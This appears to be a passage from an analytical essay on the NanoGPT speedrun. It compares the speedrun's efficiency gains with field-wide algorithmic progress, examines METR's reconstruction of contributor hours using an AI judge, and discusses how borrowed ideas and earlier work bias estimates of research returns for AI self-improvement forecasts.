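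The comparison has to use models of about the same size. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency grew 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023 for the largest training runs, but perhaps only 20-fold for runs of 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations. Neither figure applies to the speedrun, whose original code needed about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Gundlach's 2026 analysis of the speedrun gives two estimates for models of roughly the right size. One is a gain of 1.61 times a year from 2019 to 2026. Gundlach treats the original code as a product of 2019, because it follows GPT-2's design, and spreads the speedrun's gain over the seven years since then. Dividing the 31-fold speedup by the 1.1-fold gain that did not come from reducing operations leaves 28, and the seventh root of 28 is 1.61. This estimate is a poor yardstick for the speedrun because it is calculated from the speedrun's own gain.

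Gundlach's other estimate, 1.58 times a year from 2012 to 2023, comes from the separate experiments with Fogelson and colleagues. They trained small models with old and new designs and fitted curves to show how the gap between them changes with computing power. Gundlach uses the curves to estimate a total gain of 155-fold over the eleven years for runs of about 10¹⁸ operations.

Gundlach admits that the two rates are suspiciously close, given that they cover different periods and inventions. The experiments include the switch in 2017 and 2018 to the Transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and nearly all later language models, while the speedrun used a Transformer from the start. For 2019 to 2023, the years that both estimates cover, the experiments imply a gain of only 2.85-fold, while a steady 1.61-fold a year would give 6.8-fold. Gundlach thinks that some speedrun methods work only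 for this one target, and that his experiments probably missed some real innovations.

The table lists these rates alongside the speedrun's own. The last speedrun time comes from Wang (2026), who reported in June that an AI system from the developer Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. METR's labels stop at record 77, so they don't cover roughly the last 10 percent of the speedup.

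| Period | Total gain | Length | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun, start to record 19 (May 2024 to January 2025) | 14.3-fold | 7.6 months | about 70-fold |
| Speedrun, record 19 to June 2026 | 2.4-fold | 17 months | 1.9-fold |
| Field, from the speedrun itself (2019 to 2026) | 28-fold | 7 years | 1.6-fold |
| Field, from separate experiments (2012 to 2023) | 155-fold | 11 years | 1.6-fold |
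| The same experiments, 2019 to 2023 only | 2.85-fold | 4 years | 1.3-fold |

No field improves 70-fold a year, so the contributors must have been drawing on a backlog of existing ideas. The share of the early gain that this backlog explains depends on how fast we assume the field was improving. GPT-2 dates from early 2019, about six years before record 19. At 1.58-fold a year, six years of progress comes to about 16-fold, slightly more than the speedrun's 14.3-fold gain. The whole early gain would then come from catching up with the field and keeping pace with it for a few months. At 1.3-fold a year, six years of progress comes to only 4.8-fold, so a further factor of 3 would have come from something other than the backlog.

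The higher rate overstates the backlog because it includes the Transformer, which the contributors already had. The lower rate understates it because it includes only the few later improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and so misses other published methods that the speedrun used, such as normalizing the vectors that attention compares. The true backlog is probably between 5-fold and 16-fold. Muon is the only method that the provenance labels list as an invention of the period, which suggests that the backlog is in the upper part of that range.

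After record 19, the speedrun improved by a factor of 1.9 a year, a little faster than either estimate for the field. This average includes a long pause. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025. From then until June 2026, efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

Catch-up can't easily explain why progress stopped for half a year and then resumed at that speed. A change in how many people were working on the speedrun is a simpler explanation. METR counts 38 contributors up to April 2026, and the ten most productive achieved 90 percent of the total speedup, so the pace depends heavily on how much spare time a few people have. The pause and recovery also make it risky to infer from a slower year that catch-up has ended.

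### Totals since GPT-2

A forecaster looking for a better estimate of the field's pace will find much larger totals for progress since 2019. METR's April note cites two analyses of the original GPT-2 training. Gundlach finds that the cost has fallen about 75-fold, and the researcher Parker Whitfill finds that training has become 707 times as fast on fixed hardware. Yet both find that the number of operations has fallen by a factor of only about 1.6 or 1.7 a year.

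The annual rates show where the disagreement arises. Compounded over seven years, a rate of 1.6 to 1.7 gives a 27-fold to 41-fold gain. Whitfill's estimate of 707 therefore requires another factor of 17 to 26 from throughput, the number of operations the same chips complete per second. METR names 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention, a fast way to compute attention, as sources of this gain.

Gundlach's total implies a much smaller gain from throughput, a factor of about 2.7 (75 divided by 28). He also estimates from the prices of training runs that software other than better algorithms made training 2.25 times as efficient between 2019 and 2024. Multiplying this by the 1.1 from the speedrun years gives 2.5, close to 2.7, although he warns that the underlying prices could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

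The most likely reason for the difference is the treatment of hardware. New chips are fast mainly at low-precision arithmetic, and programmers have to rewrite their code to take advantage of it. An analyst who runs old and new code on the same modern chip counts the whole improvement as software, while one who starts from the 2019 cost and first removes the fall in the price of computing counts much of it as hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) warns that counting it in both places exaggerates progress. METR's July note comes close to a related mistake when it describes a figure of around 700 as a reduction in the computing power needed. On a logarithmic scale, most of Whitfill's total may come from fewer operations, but a large part comes from performing each operation faster.

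A third total looks similar to Whitfill's but measures something else. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that matching GPT-2 on a collection of 22 tests cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, a 600-fold fall. Karpathy's new code, nanochat, took many of its latest improvements from the speedrun. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly divides the 600-fold fall into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from code that suits the hardware better and 8 from better training text.

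The speedrun keeps its hardware and text fixed, so only the middle two factors are comparable. Their product is 12.5, well below Gundlach's 75. The breakdown is only a plausibility check by a writer who claims no expertise in training language models. Still, some gap is to be expected, because contributors tune the speedrun's code to reach a single loss on a single dataset, while Karpathy's model has to do well on many tests.

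None of these totals gives an independent rate for the field at the speedrun's size. All three include gains first made in the speedrun, as well as software improvements from 2019 to 2024 that the speedrun's starting code already had. That code was written in 2024 and ran efficiently on modern chips. Only its model design and optimizer were old, so the contributors started with much of the software progress in Whitfill's 707.

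### What each method can identify

Provenance labels identify borrowed ideas, while the pace comparison identifies catch-up with what others already knew. Borrowing and catch-up often go together, but a project that adopts a new tool such as FlexAttention borrows while doing little catching up. A project can also catch up without borrowing. For example, a contributor who looks for oddities in the trained model may rediscover a method from a 2018 paper they haven't read. An analyst who doesn't know the paper will label the method invented, even though it is only catch-up.

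The pace comparison also can't distinguish a project that invents at the field's pace from one that only copies each new paper as soon as it appears. Both would improve by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Since January 2025 the speedrun has improved slightly faster than that, and only the labels show that most of the gain still came from imported and adapted ideas.

Neither method gives the counterfactual gain, but together they narrow the range. If outsiders had stopped publishing in January 2025, the contributors would still have had their own inventions, which supplied about a third of the later gain. They would also still have had all the older papers, and some that they hadn't yet used supplied later gains. So they could probably have achieved more than a third of the later gain without new outside work. A third isn't a strict minimum, though, because some of their inventions, such as Bigram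 Hash Embedding, needed recent outside work. A better estimate would require dating the source of each imported and adapted idea since record 19, and METR's labels don't include those dates.

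## The work behind each gain, inside and outside the project

Provenance labels show where the speedrun's gains came from, but not how much work each gain took. The contributors didn't keep timesheets, so in July 2026 METR tried to reconstruct their hours from interviews and the code.

### Interviews about six records

METR interviewed two of the most productive contributors, who had set about 30 percent of the 82 records up to April 2026. The contributors estimated how long they had spent on six of those records, which METR chose to represent different kinds of optimization. The table also shows the hours each contributor needed per 1 percent of speedup.

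| Record | Main idea | Speedup | Hours (range) | Hours per 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | A pattern noticed in the model's attention heads | 0.7% | 25 (20–35) | 36 |
| 38 | Polar Express | 0.3% | 16 (12–24) | 53 |
| 43 | Cautious weight decay | 1.3% | 5 (3–8) | 4 |
| 46 | A schedule for increasing the batch size | 2.0% | 40 (30–60) | 20 |
| 53 | A reworked version of an old idea | 2.4% | 28 (20–40) | 12 |
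| 58 | Paired-head attention, a new form of attention | 3.1% | 28 (20–40) | 9 |
| Total | | 9.8% | 142 (105–207) | 14 |

Contributors spent much of their time searching for ideas that worked. For record 34, the contributor spent about 20 hours studying the validation text and the attention heads, mostly on ideas that failed, and then three to five hours tuning the one that worked. For record 58, the contributor spent about three days of a Christmas break trying some 30 ideas, of which only paired-head attention succeeded.

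### From six records to all of them

For the other records, METR used an AI judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The judge received each record's code changes, the discussion around the submission and the timing logs. It estimated how long one experienced engineer would need to get from the previous record to the new one, counting research, programming and experiments but not the time the chips spent training. It made one estimate from the overall change and another by adding up the separate edits. The two estimates were closely correlated (0.88), and METR took their geometric mean. The average was 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1 percent of speedup.

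For the six interview records, the judge's estimates added up to about 90 hours, while the contributors reported 142. METR therefore multiplied all the judge's estimates by 142 / 90, or 1.58. This raises the estimated work behind a 1 percent speedup from 10 hours to about 16, and gives a total of about 1,650 hours between May 2024 and April 2026. At $150 an hour, based on a junior AI researcher's salary of $300,000 a year, the labor was worth about $250,000.

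The 95 percent confidence interval for the correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, so the total could be from 1,100 to 2,700 hours, or $170,000 to $410,000. Much of the correction comes from record 46. Its contributor spent 40 hours, many of them reading, on a fairly small change that the judge thought would take about 7 hours. Without that record, the factor would be about 1.2 and the total about 1,300 hours.

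AI judges don't always err in the same direction. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a different judge estimated how long programming work would have taken METR's staff without AI. Its estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of 34 human estimates, but most were too high. So METR can't use a correction factor from other work, and has only these six records from which to calculate its own.

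Correcting every estimate by a single factor may also be wrong. Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had tracked their time. The model ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers' own advance estimates did (correlations of 0.44 and 0.50 with the tracked times), but it overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. If METR's judge does the same, multiplying every estimate by 1.58 makes the estimates for easy records too high and still leaves those for hard records too low.

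### Cost before and after record 19

METR estimates that a 1 percent speedup cost about $200 before record 19, which contributors reached in January 2025, and about $2,500 afterwards. Because speedups compound, it takes about 70 speedups of 1 percent to double efficiency, so a doubling cost about $14,000 before that record and $175,000 after it. These figures are consistent with METR's totals of about $50,000 worth of work for the first 3.8 doublings and $200,000 for the next 1.2.

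The work needed for a given speedup rose because the gains shrank. With METR's correction, the average record took about 18 hours in the early period and 21 in the later one, while the average speedup fell from about 15 percent to 1.3 percent. METR found no upward trend in hours, even though it had told the judge to treat later records as harder because the code had become more complex. The estimates could still hide some increase if they skew toward the middle, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's did.

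METR notes that other people had already done most of the work behind the early records. The $200 covers only the cost of adopting known methods. The $2,500 is a better guide to the cost of new progress, but it also leaves out work done outside the project, since about two thirds of the later gain came from imported and adapted ideas.

Neither figure includes computing costs. These were small for the two contributors METR interviewed, who each bought or received about $3,000 to $4,000 worth of computing for all their records. One of them spent about $3,000 on 18 records, or about $170 per record, which is slightly more than the cost of an hour's labor at METR's rate.

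### What the hours leave out

The same contributor spent about 500 hours that year thinking about the speedrun and discussing ideas with others, without assigning the time to any particular record. Spread over 18 records, this comes to 28 hours each, more than the 20 hours METR's total implies for an average record. METR's main text mentions "several days" of such thinking, but 500 hours is more than 60 eight-hour days. If everyone had done as much background thinking per record, the total would rise from 1,650 hours to about 3,900. That estimate is probably too high, since many people set only one record and may never have been so absorbed in the project.

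The estimate also omits people who tried to set a record and failed. METR is somewhat reassured that a few people produced most of the speedup, because this suggests there is no large pool of others whose time matters. But all 38 contributors in its count succeeded at least once, so we can't tell from their results how many others worked on the speedrun for a month and gave up.

Successful contributors also spent weeks on work that led to no record. The interview figures leave out those weeks, though they include time spent on failed ideas while the contributor was working toward a particular record. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* advises readers to have 20 bad ideas first and learn from them, so the omitted weeks could add up to a lot of work.

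The largest omission is probably the work of outside researchers, as in record 43. Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at each training step, had been doing more harm than good in the speedrun. *Cautious Weight Decay* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) proposes shrinking a parameter only if the optimizer is already moving it toward zero. Srivastava added this one-line change to the speedrun in about five hours and made training 1.3 percent faster.

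The paper has nine authors, from the University of Texas at Austin and Google. They analyzed the method mathematically and tested it with three optimizers on models of up to 2 billion parameters. The experiments took about 20,000 hours of H100 time, enough for more than 60,000 of the speedrun's training runs at the time. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the computing cost $40,000, not counting the authors' pay. Srivastava's five hours were worth $750 at METR's rate. METR can reasonably ignore the contributors' computing costs, but an estimate of upstream effort would have to include the researchers' computing as well as their time.

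For record 46, it's hard even to say which outside work should count. Srivastava, writing as varunneal, cites nine outside sources to explain the batch-size schedule. One is *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, from the Allen Institute for AI, in which Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) study how much text a model can process in each step before larger batches start to harm training. Two others come from the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, who had adopted Muon from the speedrun. The record needed some of this work, but nobody can say how much it needed from each source.

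### Whether inventions cost more than imports

METR's judge estimates that a 1 percent speedup takes about 2 hours if the idea is imported and roughly eight times as long if it is invented. In the interviews, however, imported ideas took slightly more time per 1 percent than the others. Records 38, 43 and 46, which METR describes as clearly inspired by outside literature, together took 61 hours and produced 3.6 percent of speedup, or 17 hours per 1 percent. The other three took 81 hours and produced 6.2 percent, or 13 hours per 1 percent.

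Six records are too few for a firm comparison. The three inspired by outside literature ranged from 4 to 53 hours per 1 percent. Without record 43, their average would rise from 17 to 24, and without record 38 it would fall to 14. The grouping is also debatable, because the contributor described record 53 as based on an old idea. Moving it into the literature group makes the two averages 15 and 14. All three literature records are Srivastava's, so the comparison partly reflects how one person works.

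The interview comparison uses different categories from the judge's. Of the six records, METR labels only Polar Express as imported; it labels records 43 and 46 "adapted". Polar Express took 53 hours per 1 percent, compared with 9 for paired-head attention, which METR labels invented. The judge's result was the opposite, but this comparison has only one record on each side.

The eightfold gap is doubtful too, because most of the imported gain came early, when every kind of gain was cheap. Suppose imports and inventions cost the same at any given time: $200 per 1 percent before record 19 and $2,500 after it. Inventions produced about half of their gain in each period, so they would average about $1,370 per 1 percent. METR's totals don't show exactly how much of the imported gain came late. Imports would average $200 if none of it did and about $790 if as much did as the totals allow. Inventions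 would then look 1.7 to 6.8 times as expensive as imports, even though both cost the same in each period.

METR also built some of the gap into the judge's instructions. The prompt had a place for each record's classification, and METR told the judge that "invented techniques require more exploration than imported ones". Its examples of typical effort were about 4 hours for a known technique that is easy to implement, 10 for one from a recent paper and 35 or more for a new invention. If the judge followed these examples, it would give an invention between 3.5 and 9 times as many hours as an import, whatever the code looked like.

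METR had a good reason for the instruction, because finished code doesn't show the dead ends that came before it, and even with the instruction the judge underestimated the contributors' hours. But if the judge sees the labels and gives inventions higher estimates because of them, those estimates aren't evidence that inventions take longer. METR could check by removing the labels and running the judge again. It could also compare imports with inventions only among records set after January 2025, when gains were consistently small.

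Imports may well have taken much less work than new ideas at first and then lost most of that advantage. Adding a tested method to an outdated model takes little searching. Once contributors have used the obvious methods, they have to read many papers to find one that still helps, and then get it to work in code that other people have already tuned heavily. Many of these attempts fail, much as they do when looking for a new idea. All six interview records come from this later period, so they don't conflict with the possibility that imports took little work in 2024.

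### Counting upstream work

Counting upstream effort would make borrowed ideas appear to have taken far more work, but there is no obvious rule for how much to count. The US Department of Defense faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when it wanted to know how much recent research had contributed to its weapons. In *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), teams of specialists traced the technology in 20 military systems back to 710 research events, each consisting of a new idea and the work of testing it. Each team had about three months, and the department acknowledged that a longer search would have found more events.

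The teams counted only research done after the Second World War. They needed a cutoff because every idea has predecessors, but any cutoff excludes some relevant work. Some basic research with no particular use in mind had taken 20 years or more to be used in a weapon. Similarly, an analyst of the speedrun who counted only work done since May 2024 would include *Cautious Weight Decay* but leave out the earlier work behind ordinary weight decay and the Newton–Schulz iteration.

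After choosing a cutoff, the analyst could count all the hours behind a borrowed paper. This measures how much research went into the idea, but usually overstates how much work the project would have needed to find it alone. A speedrunner could have discovered cautious weight decay without proving theorems or training a model with 2 billion parameters. If analysts of several projects each count the whole paper, they also count the same work several times.

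Dividing the hours among the projects that use the paper avoids the double counting. But companies often don't disclose their methods, so nobody knows how many projects use a paper. That number also keeps growing, so the estimated hours behind a 2025 record would keep falling for years. Equal shares also assign as many hours to a volunteer who saves two seconds as to a company that saves millions of dollars.

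The analyst could instead count only the time the project spends finding and adapting the idea, as METR does. This is all the work that the project's use of the idea adds, as long as other people publish their research for free, because one more reader makes no extra work for them.

The choice matters a lot. Suppose a paper took 2,000 hours of work and 40 projects use its method. A contributor to one of these projects spends 10 hours finding and adapting the method, which makes training 2 percent faster. Labor costs $150 an hour.

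| Upstream hours counted | Total hours | Hours per 1 percent | Cost per 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 2,010 | 1,005 | $150,750 |
| An equal share, 2,000 / 40 = 50 | 60 | 30 | $4,500 |
| None, only finding and adapting | 10 | 5 | $750 |

The highest cost is about 200 times the lowest, while the costs at the two ends of METR's confidence interval differ by a factor of only 2.4. The equal share is also sensitive to the number of users. The cost per 1 percent would be $38,250 with 4 projects and $1,125 with 400.

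For a real paper, the 2,000 hours would also be a guess. *ICLR Points* (Luo, 2025) compares the effort per paper across areas of computer science without measuring hours. Luo divides the number of professors in an area by the number of papers at its leading conferences, counting a professor who works in several areas as an equal fraction in each. By this measure, a paper on operating systems takes about four times as much effort as one on machine learning, and a paper on programming languages about five times. So an analyst who assumed that every borrowed paper took the same effort would probably undercount the work behind software tools such as FlexAttention. But Luo's method gives only averages, and it leaves out students and company engineers, who do much of the research borrowed for the speedrun.

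Counting only the work of finding and adapting an idea leaves out less of the total work in some industries than in others. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes a study of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. Imitating a product cost on average 65 percent as much as developing the original, and for about one product in seven it cost at least as much. Imitators had to build factories and start up production, and they often lacked know-how that the original company kept to itself. A speedrunner, by contrast, can copy a line of code from a paper that explains how it works. If each of the nine people behind *Cautious Weight Decay* had spent just one 40-hour week on it, Srivastava's five hours would be 1.4 percent of their time.

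Which rule to use depends on what the analyst wants to know. The contributors' own hours are enough to predict how many hours their next 1 percent will take. To estimate the return on research across the whole field, the analyst has to compare all the hours, including those behind papers that helped nobody, with the gains of every project that benefited. None of the three rules gives the hours needed by a laboratory without access to outside research. Such a laboratory would have to find the idea itself, which would usually take longer than adapting a paper but might take much less time than writing one.

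## How imported ideas distort an estimate of returns

Borrowed ideas can make an estimate of r too high or too low. Ideas that arrive during the measurement period add to the project's gains but not to its hours, which raises the estimate. Work that outsiders finished before the period lowers the estimate if the analyst leaves it out of the total effort.

### A model with two sources of ideas

In the Jones equation, progress depends on the project's own research effort I and on the efficiency A it has already reached. Let B be the stock of outside knowledge that the project can use, including papers, software libraries and whatever contributors pick up from other laboratories. Adding it to the equation gives

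growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × B^φ × A^(−β)

The exponent φ (phi) describes how much the project benefits from outside knowledge. If φ equals 0, the project doesn't benefit at all, and the equation reduces to the original. If φ equals 1, doubling outside knowledge doubles the rate of progress from the same research effort.

To estimate r, an analyst can look for a period of steady growth and divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Write g_A, g_I and g_B for the growth rates of efficiency, effort and outside knowledge. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the products into sums, and the yearly change in each side is

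change in ln(g_A) = λ × g_I + φ × g_B − β × g_A

If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the left-hand side is zero, so β × g_A = λ × g_I + φ × g_B. Dividing by β × g_I gives

g_A / g_I = λ/β + (φ/β) × (g_B / g_I)

The analyst measures the ratio on the left, but only the first term on the right, λ/β, is the return on the project's own research. The second term comes from imported ideas. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive the formula without B, so the measured ratio exactly equals the returns to research. That works if the effort figure covers everyone whose ideas contributed to the gain, but not if the project borrows ideas from people the figure leaves out.

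For example, suppose β is 1, λ is 0.6 and effort grows by 0.5 a year. (These are continuous rates, so effort multiplies by e^0.5, or about 1.65, each year.) Suppose also that outside ideas add φ × g_B = 0.3. Efficiency then grows by 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.6 a year, and the measured r is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. The analyst would put the project above the threshold of 1, although its internal r is only 0.6. If outside knowledge stopped growing, progress would eventually slow to half its previous rate.

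The error is larger when effort grows slowly. With the same inflow of outside ideas, the measured r would be 0.9 if effort grew by 1 a year, and 3.6 if it grew by 0.1. If effort didn't grow at all, the project would still improve by 0.3 a year, and the measured r would be infinite. The error is therefore worst for a project like the speedrun, where a few volunteers may work roughly the same hours each year while the literature keeps growing, and milder for a company that doubles its research effort every year.

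An inflow of 0.3 is plausible for small language models. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the field's progress at this scale at about 1.6-fold a year, a continuous rate of 0.47. If B grows at about that rate, φ would have to be 0.64 to produce an inflow of 0.3. Nobody has measured φ, and the ratio alone is not enough to determine it.

The model also treats outside knowledge as independent of the project, although some of it, such as Polar Express, is a response to the project's own research. Subtracting all outside knowledge gives a fair estimate of what the project could do in isolation, but understates what its research achieves while it can exchange ideas with others.

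### Leaving out earlier work

An analyst can also calculate r from two dates by dividing the doublings of efficiency between them by the doublings of cumulative effort. METR converted reconstructed hours into dollars and estimated that contributors had done about $50,000 worth of work by record 19 in January 2025 and $250,000 worth by April 2026. Over that period they cut the training time by 57 percent, which made training 2.33 times as fast, a gain of 1.22 doublings. Effort grew fivefold, or 2.32 doublings, so r is 1.22 / 2.32 = 0.52.

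This calculation assumes that nobody had done any relevant research before the speedrun began, but the code behind record 19 already contained years of other people's work. Suppose, for illustration, that this work was worth $1 million. Total effort then grew from $1.05 million to $1.25 million, which is only a quarter of a doubling, and r is 4.8. The same gain and hours can therefore give an r of about 0.5 or nearly 5, depending on the value of the earlier work, which nobody has measured.

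The Jones equation shows why the starting stock matters. If λ equals 1, adding up progress over time gives

A^β = constant × (E₀ + E)

where E is the project's cumulative effort and E₀ is the effort it would have needed to reach its starting point, working at its own level of productivity. E₀ is not the historical cost of the outside research, and could be much smaller.

E₀ also affects how quickly the effort needed for further progress should grow. In this model, the effort needed for another 1 percent gain is proportional to E₀ + E. It should rise steeply if E₀ is small, because the contributors' own work quickly multiplies the total, and stay almost flat if E₀ is large, because their work hardly changes the total. The last column of the table splits the gain since record 19, measured in doublings, into two halves and compares the effort the second half took with the effort the first half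 took.

| Earlier work added to both dates | Total effort, January 2025 to April 2026 | Doublings of effort | r | Second half's cost relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 to $250,000 | 2.32 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| $100,000 | $150,000 to $350,000 | 1.22 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| $1 million | $1.05 million to $1.25 million | 0.25 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| $10 million | $10.05 million to $10.25 million | 0.03 | 43 | 1.0 |

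Counting only $100,000 of earlier work, about four months of one researcher's time at METR's rate, raises r from 0.5 to the threshold of 1. METR finds that the average cost of a 1 percent speedup was "remarkably stable" over any sizable stretch since record 19. That is hard to reconcile with the top row, where the second half of the gain costs more than twice as much as the first. An analyst who reports r = 0.5 from the project's spending alone probably underestimates r.

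The other rows could easily be too optimistic, though. They raise r by adding the same sum for earlier outside research at both dates, which assumes that outsiders stopped working in January 2025. If the relevant outside work had instead grown from $1 million to $2 million by April 2026, total effort would have grown from $1.05 million to $2.25 million, and r would be 1.1 rather than 4.8.

### What the flat cost means

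METR takes the flat cost as a sign that β is close to zero. In the two-source model, however, a steady supply of outside ideas could produce the same flat cost while the project's own ideas were running out.

If λ equals 1, the effort needed for each 1 percent speedup is proportional to A^β / B^φ. It rises as the project gets more efficient and falls as outside knowledge grows, so it stays flat if

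β × g_A = φ × g_B

Efficiency grew 2.33-fold in about fifteen months, a continuous rate of about 0.68 a year. If β is 0.5, growing difficulty raises the effort needed for a 1 percent speedup at a rate of 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34 a year. Without imported ideas, that effort would have risen by 53 percent over the period. Imported ideas that reduced it at the same rate would cancel the increase, and the contributors would notice no change.

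Whether outside ideas could have added 0.34 a year depends on how fast the field was moving. At 1.6-fold a year, φ would have to be about 0.7, which seems reasonable for a project that took about two thirds of its later gain from imported and adapted ideas. But the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply only 1.3-fold a year for 2019 to 2023. At that rate φ would have to be 1.3, which seems high, because doubling outside knowledge would then make the same work produce progress about two and a half times as fast. The inflow would have to be twice as large to hide a β of 1, which would require φ above 1 even at the faster rate. Outside ideas could plausibly have hidden a moderate rise in difficulty, but probably not a severe one.

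Another possible explanation is that the contributors themselves improved. If a contributor achieves more per hour than a year earlier, effective effort has grown faster than hours, and an r calculated from hours is too high. The two contributors METR interviewed said that experience had not reduced the time they needed to find an improvement. Their intuition and their software for running experiments kept getting better, they said, but fewer ideas remained. This is direct, though anecdotal, evidence that ideas were getting harder to find.

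Some of the better tools also came from outside. METR (2026) lists four records between late 2025 and early 2026 that credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for the attention window, a bug that people had missed for months. The developers of these agents didn't disclose how much computing power the agents used, and METR doesn't know how many attempts failed. If AI tools make each improvement easier for the contributors, the speedrun benefits from a large amount of research that isn't counted in its hours.

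The effort required may also have risen without METR detecting it. If β were 0.5 and there were no inflow, the second half of the gain would have taken about 24 percent more effort than the first. METR's AI judge estimated an average of 13 hours per record, with a typical variation of 8 hours between records. A comparison of two groups of about 32 records therefore has a sampling error of about 15 percent, before allowing for the large differences in speedup between records. METR calls its conclusion "very weak".

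These explanations have different consequences for r. If β really is zero, r has no upper limit. If β is 0.5, r is twice λ, so r is 2 if contributors never duplicate one another's work (λ = 1) but only 0.8 if λ is 0.4. The flat cost can't be used to estimate λ, which requires data on what happens when many more people work on the problem at the same time.

Better documentation could show whether a steady inflow of outside ideas was sustaining the gains or ideas had not become harder to find. If the sources behind each record were dated, an analyst could pick out the later gains that needed nothing published after January 2025. The hours needed for these gains should have risen by about half if inflow had been hiding a β of 0.5, and stayed flat if β were zero. Contributors would have to log their hours, including those spent on failures, because estimates of hours based on code are too rough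 to show the difference.

Pauses in the work offer another way to test for imported ideas. Outsiders went on publishing while the record was stuck near 3 minutes in the first half of 2025. If their ideas had been adding 0.34 a year, the contributors who resumed work in July should have needed about 16 percent less effort to find each improvement than before the pause. With β equal to zero and no inflow, the pause should have made no difference. One six-month pause is too short to show such a small effect in METR's data, but an analyst could combine pauses from many competitions. Statistical comparisons of a project's own research with outside research use the same kind of variation on a larger scale.

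### Catch-up and the appearance of diminishing returns

The steady-growth formula also fails while a project is catching up with the field. In the earlier example, efficiency grows by 0.6 a year once growth is steady. Suppose that during catch-up it grows by 1.2 a year, with effort still growing by 0.5. The measured r is then 1.2 / 0.5 = 2.4, four times the internal value. The equation for the change in ln(g_A) gives 0.3 + 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.6, so growth is slowing sharply. An analyst who assumes steady growth will extrapolate a rate of progress that is already falling.

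An analyst who fits one curve to the whole history makes the opposite mistake. In METR's figures, a doubling cost about $14,000 before record 19 and $175,000 afterwards, or 12.5 times as much. The early period covers about 3.8 doublings and the later one 1.2, so their midpoints are 2.5 doublings apart. If one Jones curve with λ = 1 describes both periods, then 2^(2.5 × β) = 12.5. This gives a β of about 1.5 and an r of about 0.7, which looks like steeply diminishing returns.

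Yet the effort needed for each gain could have been constant within each period. β would then be zero both before and after record 19, and the apparent rise in difficulty would come entirely from the change from one period to the next. The slowdown is real, but it shows how fast a project can exhaust a backlog of other people's results. To estimate r, a forecaster needs to know how fast new results get harder to find.

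Starting the measurement later, as METR does, avoids much of this problem but not the problem of earlier effort. By record 19, the code contained even more outside research than the original code had, so the choice of E₀ matters more. Cunningham and colleagues cite the smooth historical rate of algorithmic progress to justify using the steady-growth formula for AI as a whole. They list measuring returns away from a steady path as future work.

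### Estimates for whole companies

Analysts who study AI companies rather than competitions face the same mismatch. They can estimate a company's effort from its staff and computing power, but their efficiency figure is usually for language models in general, which many companies and universities have improved.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made an estimate of this kind in 2025, using data for OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The company's spending on computing grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85. To combine them, Ho and Whitfill gave computing a weight of 0.67, roughly its share of research spending, and staff the remaining 0.33. They took software progress to be 1.1 a year, which is about threefold. The calculation is

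effort growth = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

The weights hardly matter. Ho and Whitfill think that computing's share could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.75, and r stays between 0.93 and 0.99 over that range. (They also argue that limited computing power would reduce the value that matters for a takeoff.)

Spending shares are reasonable weights for inputs that a company buys. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, a company that wants to keep its costs down will shift money between staff and chips until the last dollar spent on each is equally useful. An input's share of spending then shows how strongly research output responds to it. Published research is free to read, so it has no share of spending, and the method gives it a weight of zero however useful it is.

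Ho and Whitfill argue that leaving out academic research may make estimates of r too low. They think academic staff and computing power are probably growing more slowly than the companies' own, and note that companies own a rising share of large computing clusters. Adding academic research would then make total effort grow more slowly than company effort alone. The same progress would correspond to fewer doublings of effort, which raises r.

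Because r is a ratio of growth rates, the argument depends on how fast effort grows. If an analyst doubles the effort figure for every year, perhaps after finding that a company has twice as many researchers as it reported, the growth rate doesn't change and neither does r. Academic research could be ten times as large as company research without affecting r, as long as both grew at the same rate. Size matters only when the rates differ, because it determines how much the slower group lowers the average growth rate.

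Suppose, for illustration, that academic research relevant to language models is as large as company research and grows by 0.3 a year. Total effort then grows by (1.15 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.73 a year, and the estimate of r rises from 0.96 to about 1.5. But the correction shrinks over time if both groups keep growing at these rates. After two years, companies would do about 85 percent of the research, total effort would be growing by 1.02 a year, and the same rate of progress would imply an r of about 1.1.

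Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that counting ideas from outside the major companies may greatly overstate their usefulness, because few outsiders can test whether a method works at the scale of the largest models. If so, academic research deserves little weight and the correction is small. Choosing which research to count is also difficult. Their alternative measure of effort, the number of papers on natural language processing, omits work from computer vision that is used in language models, such as residual connections, which let information bypass a layer of the network. Adding every computer vision paper would include that work, but also a great deal of research that never helped improve a language model.

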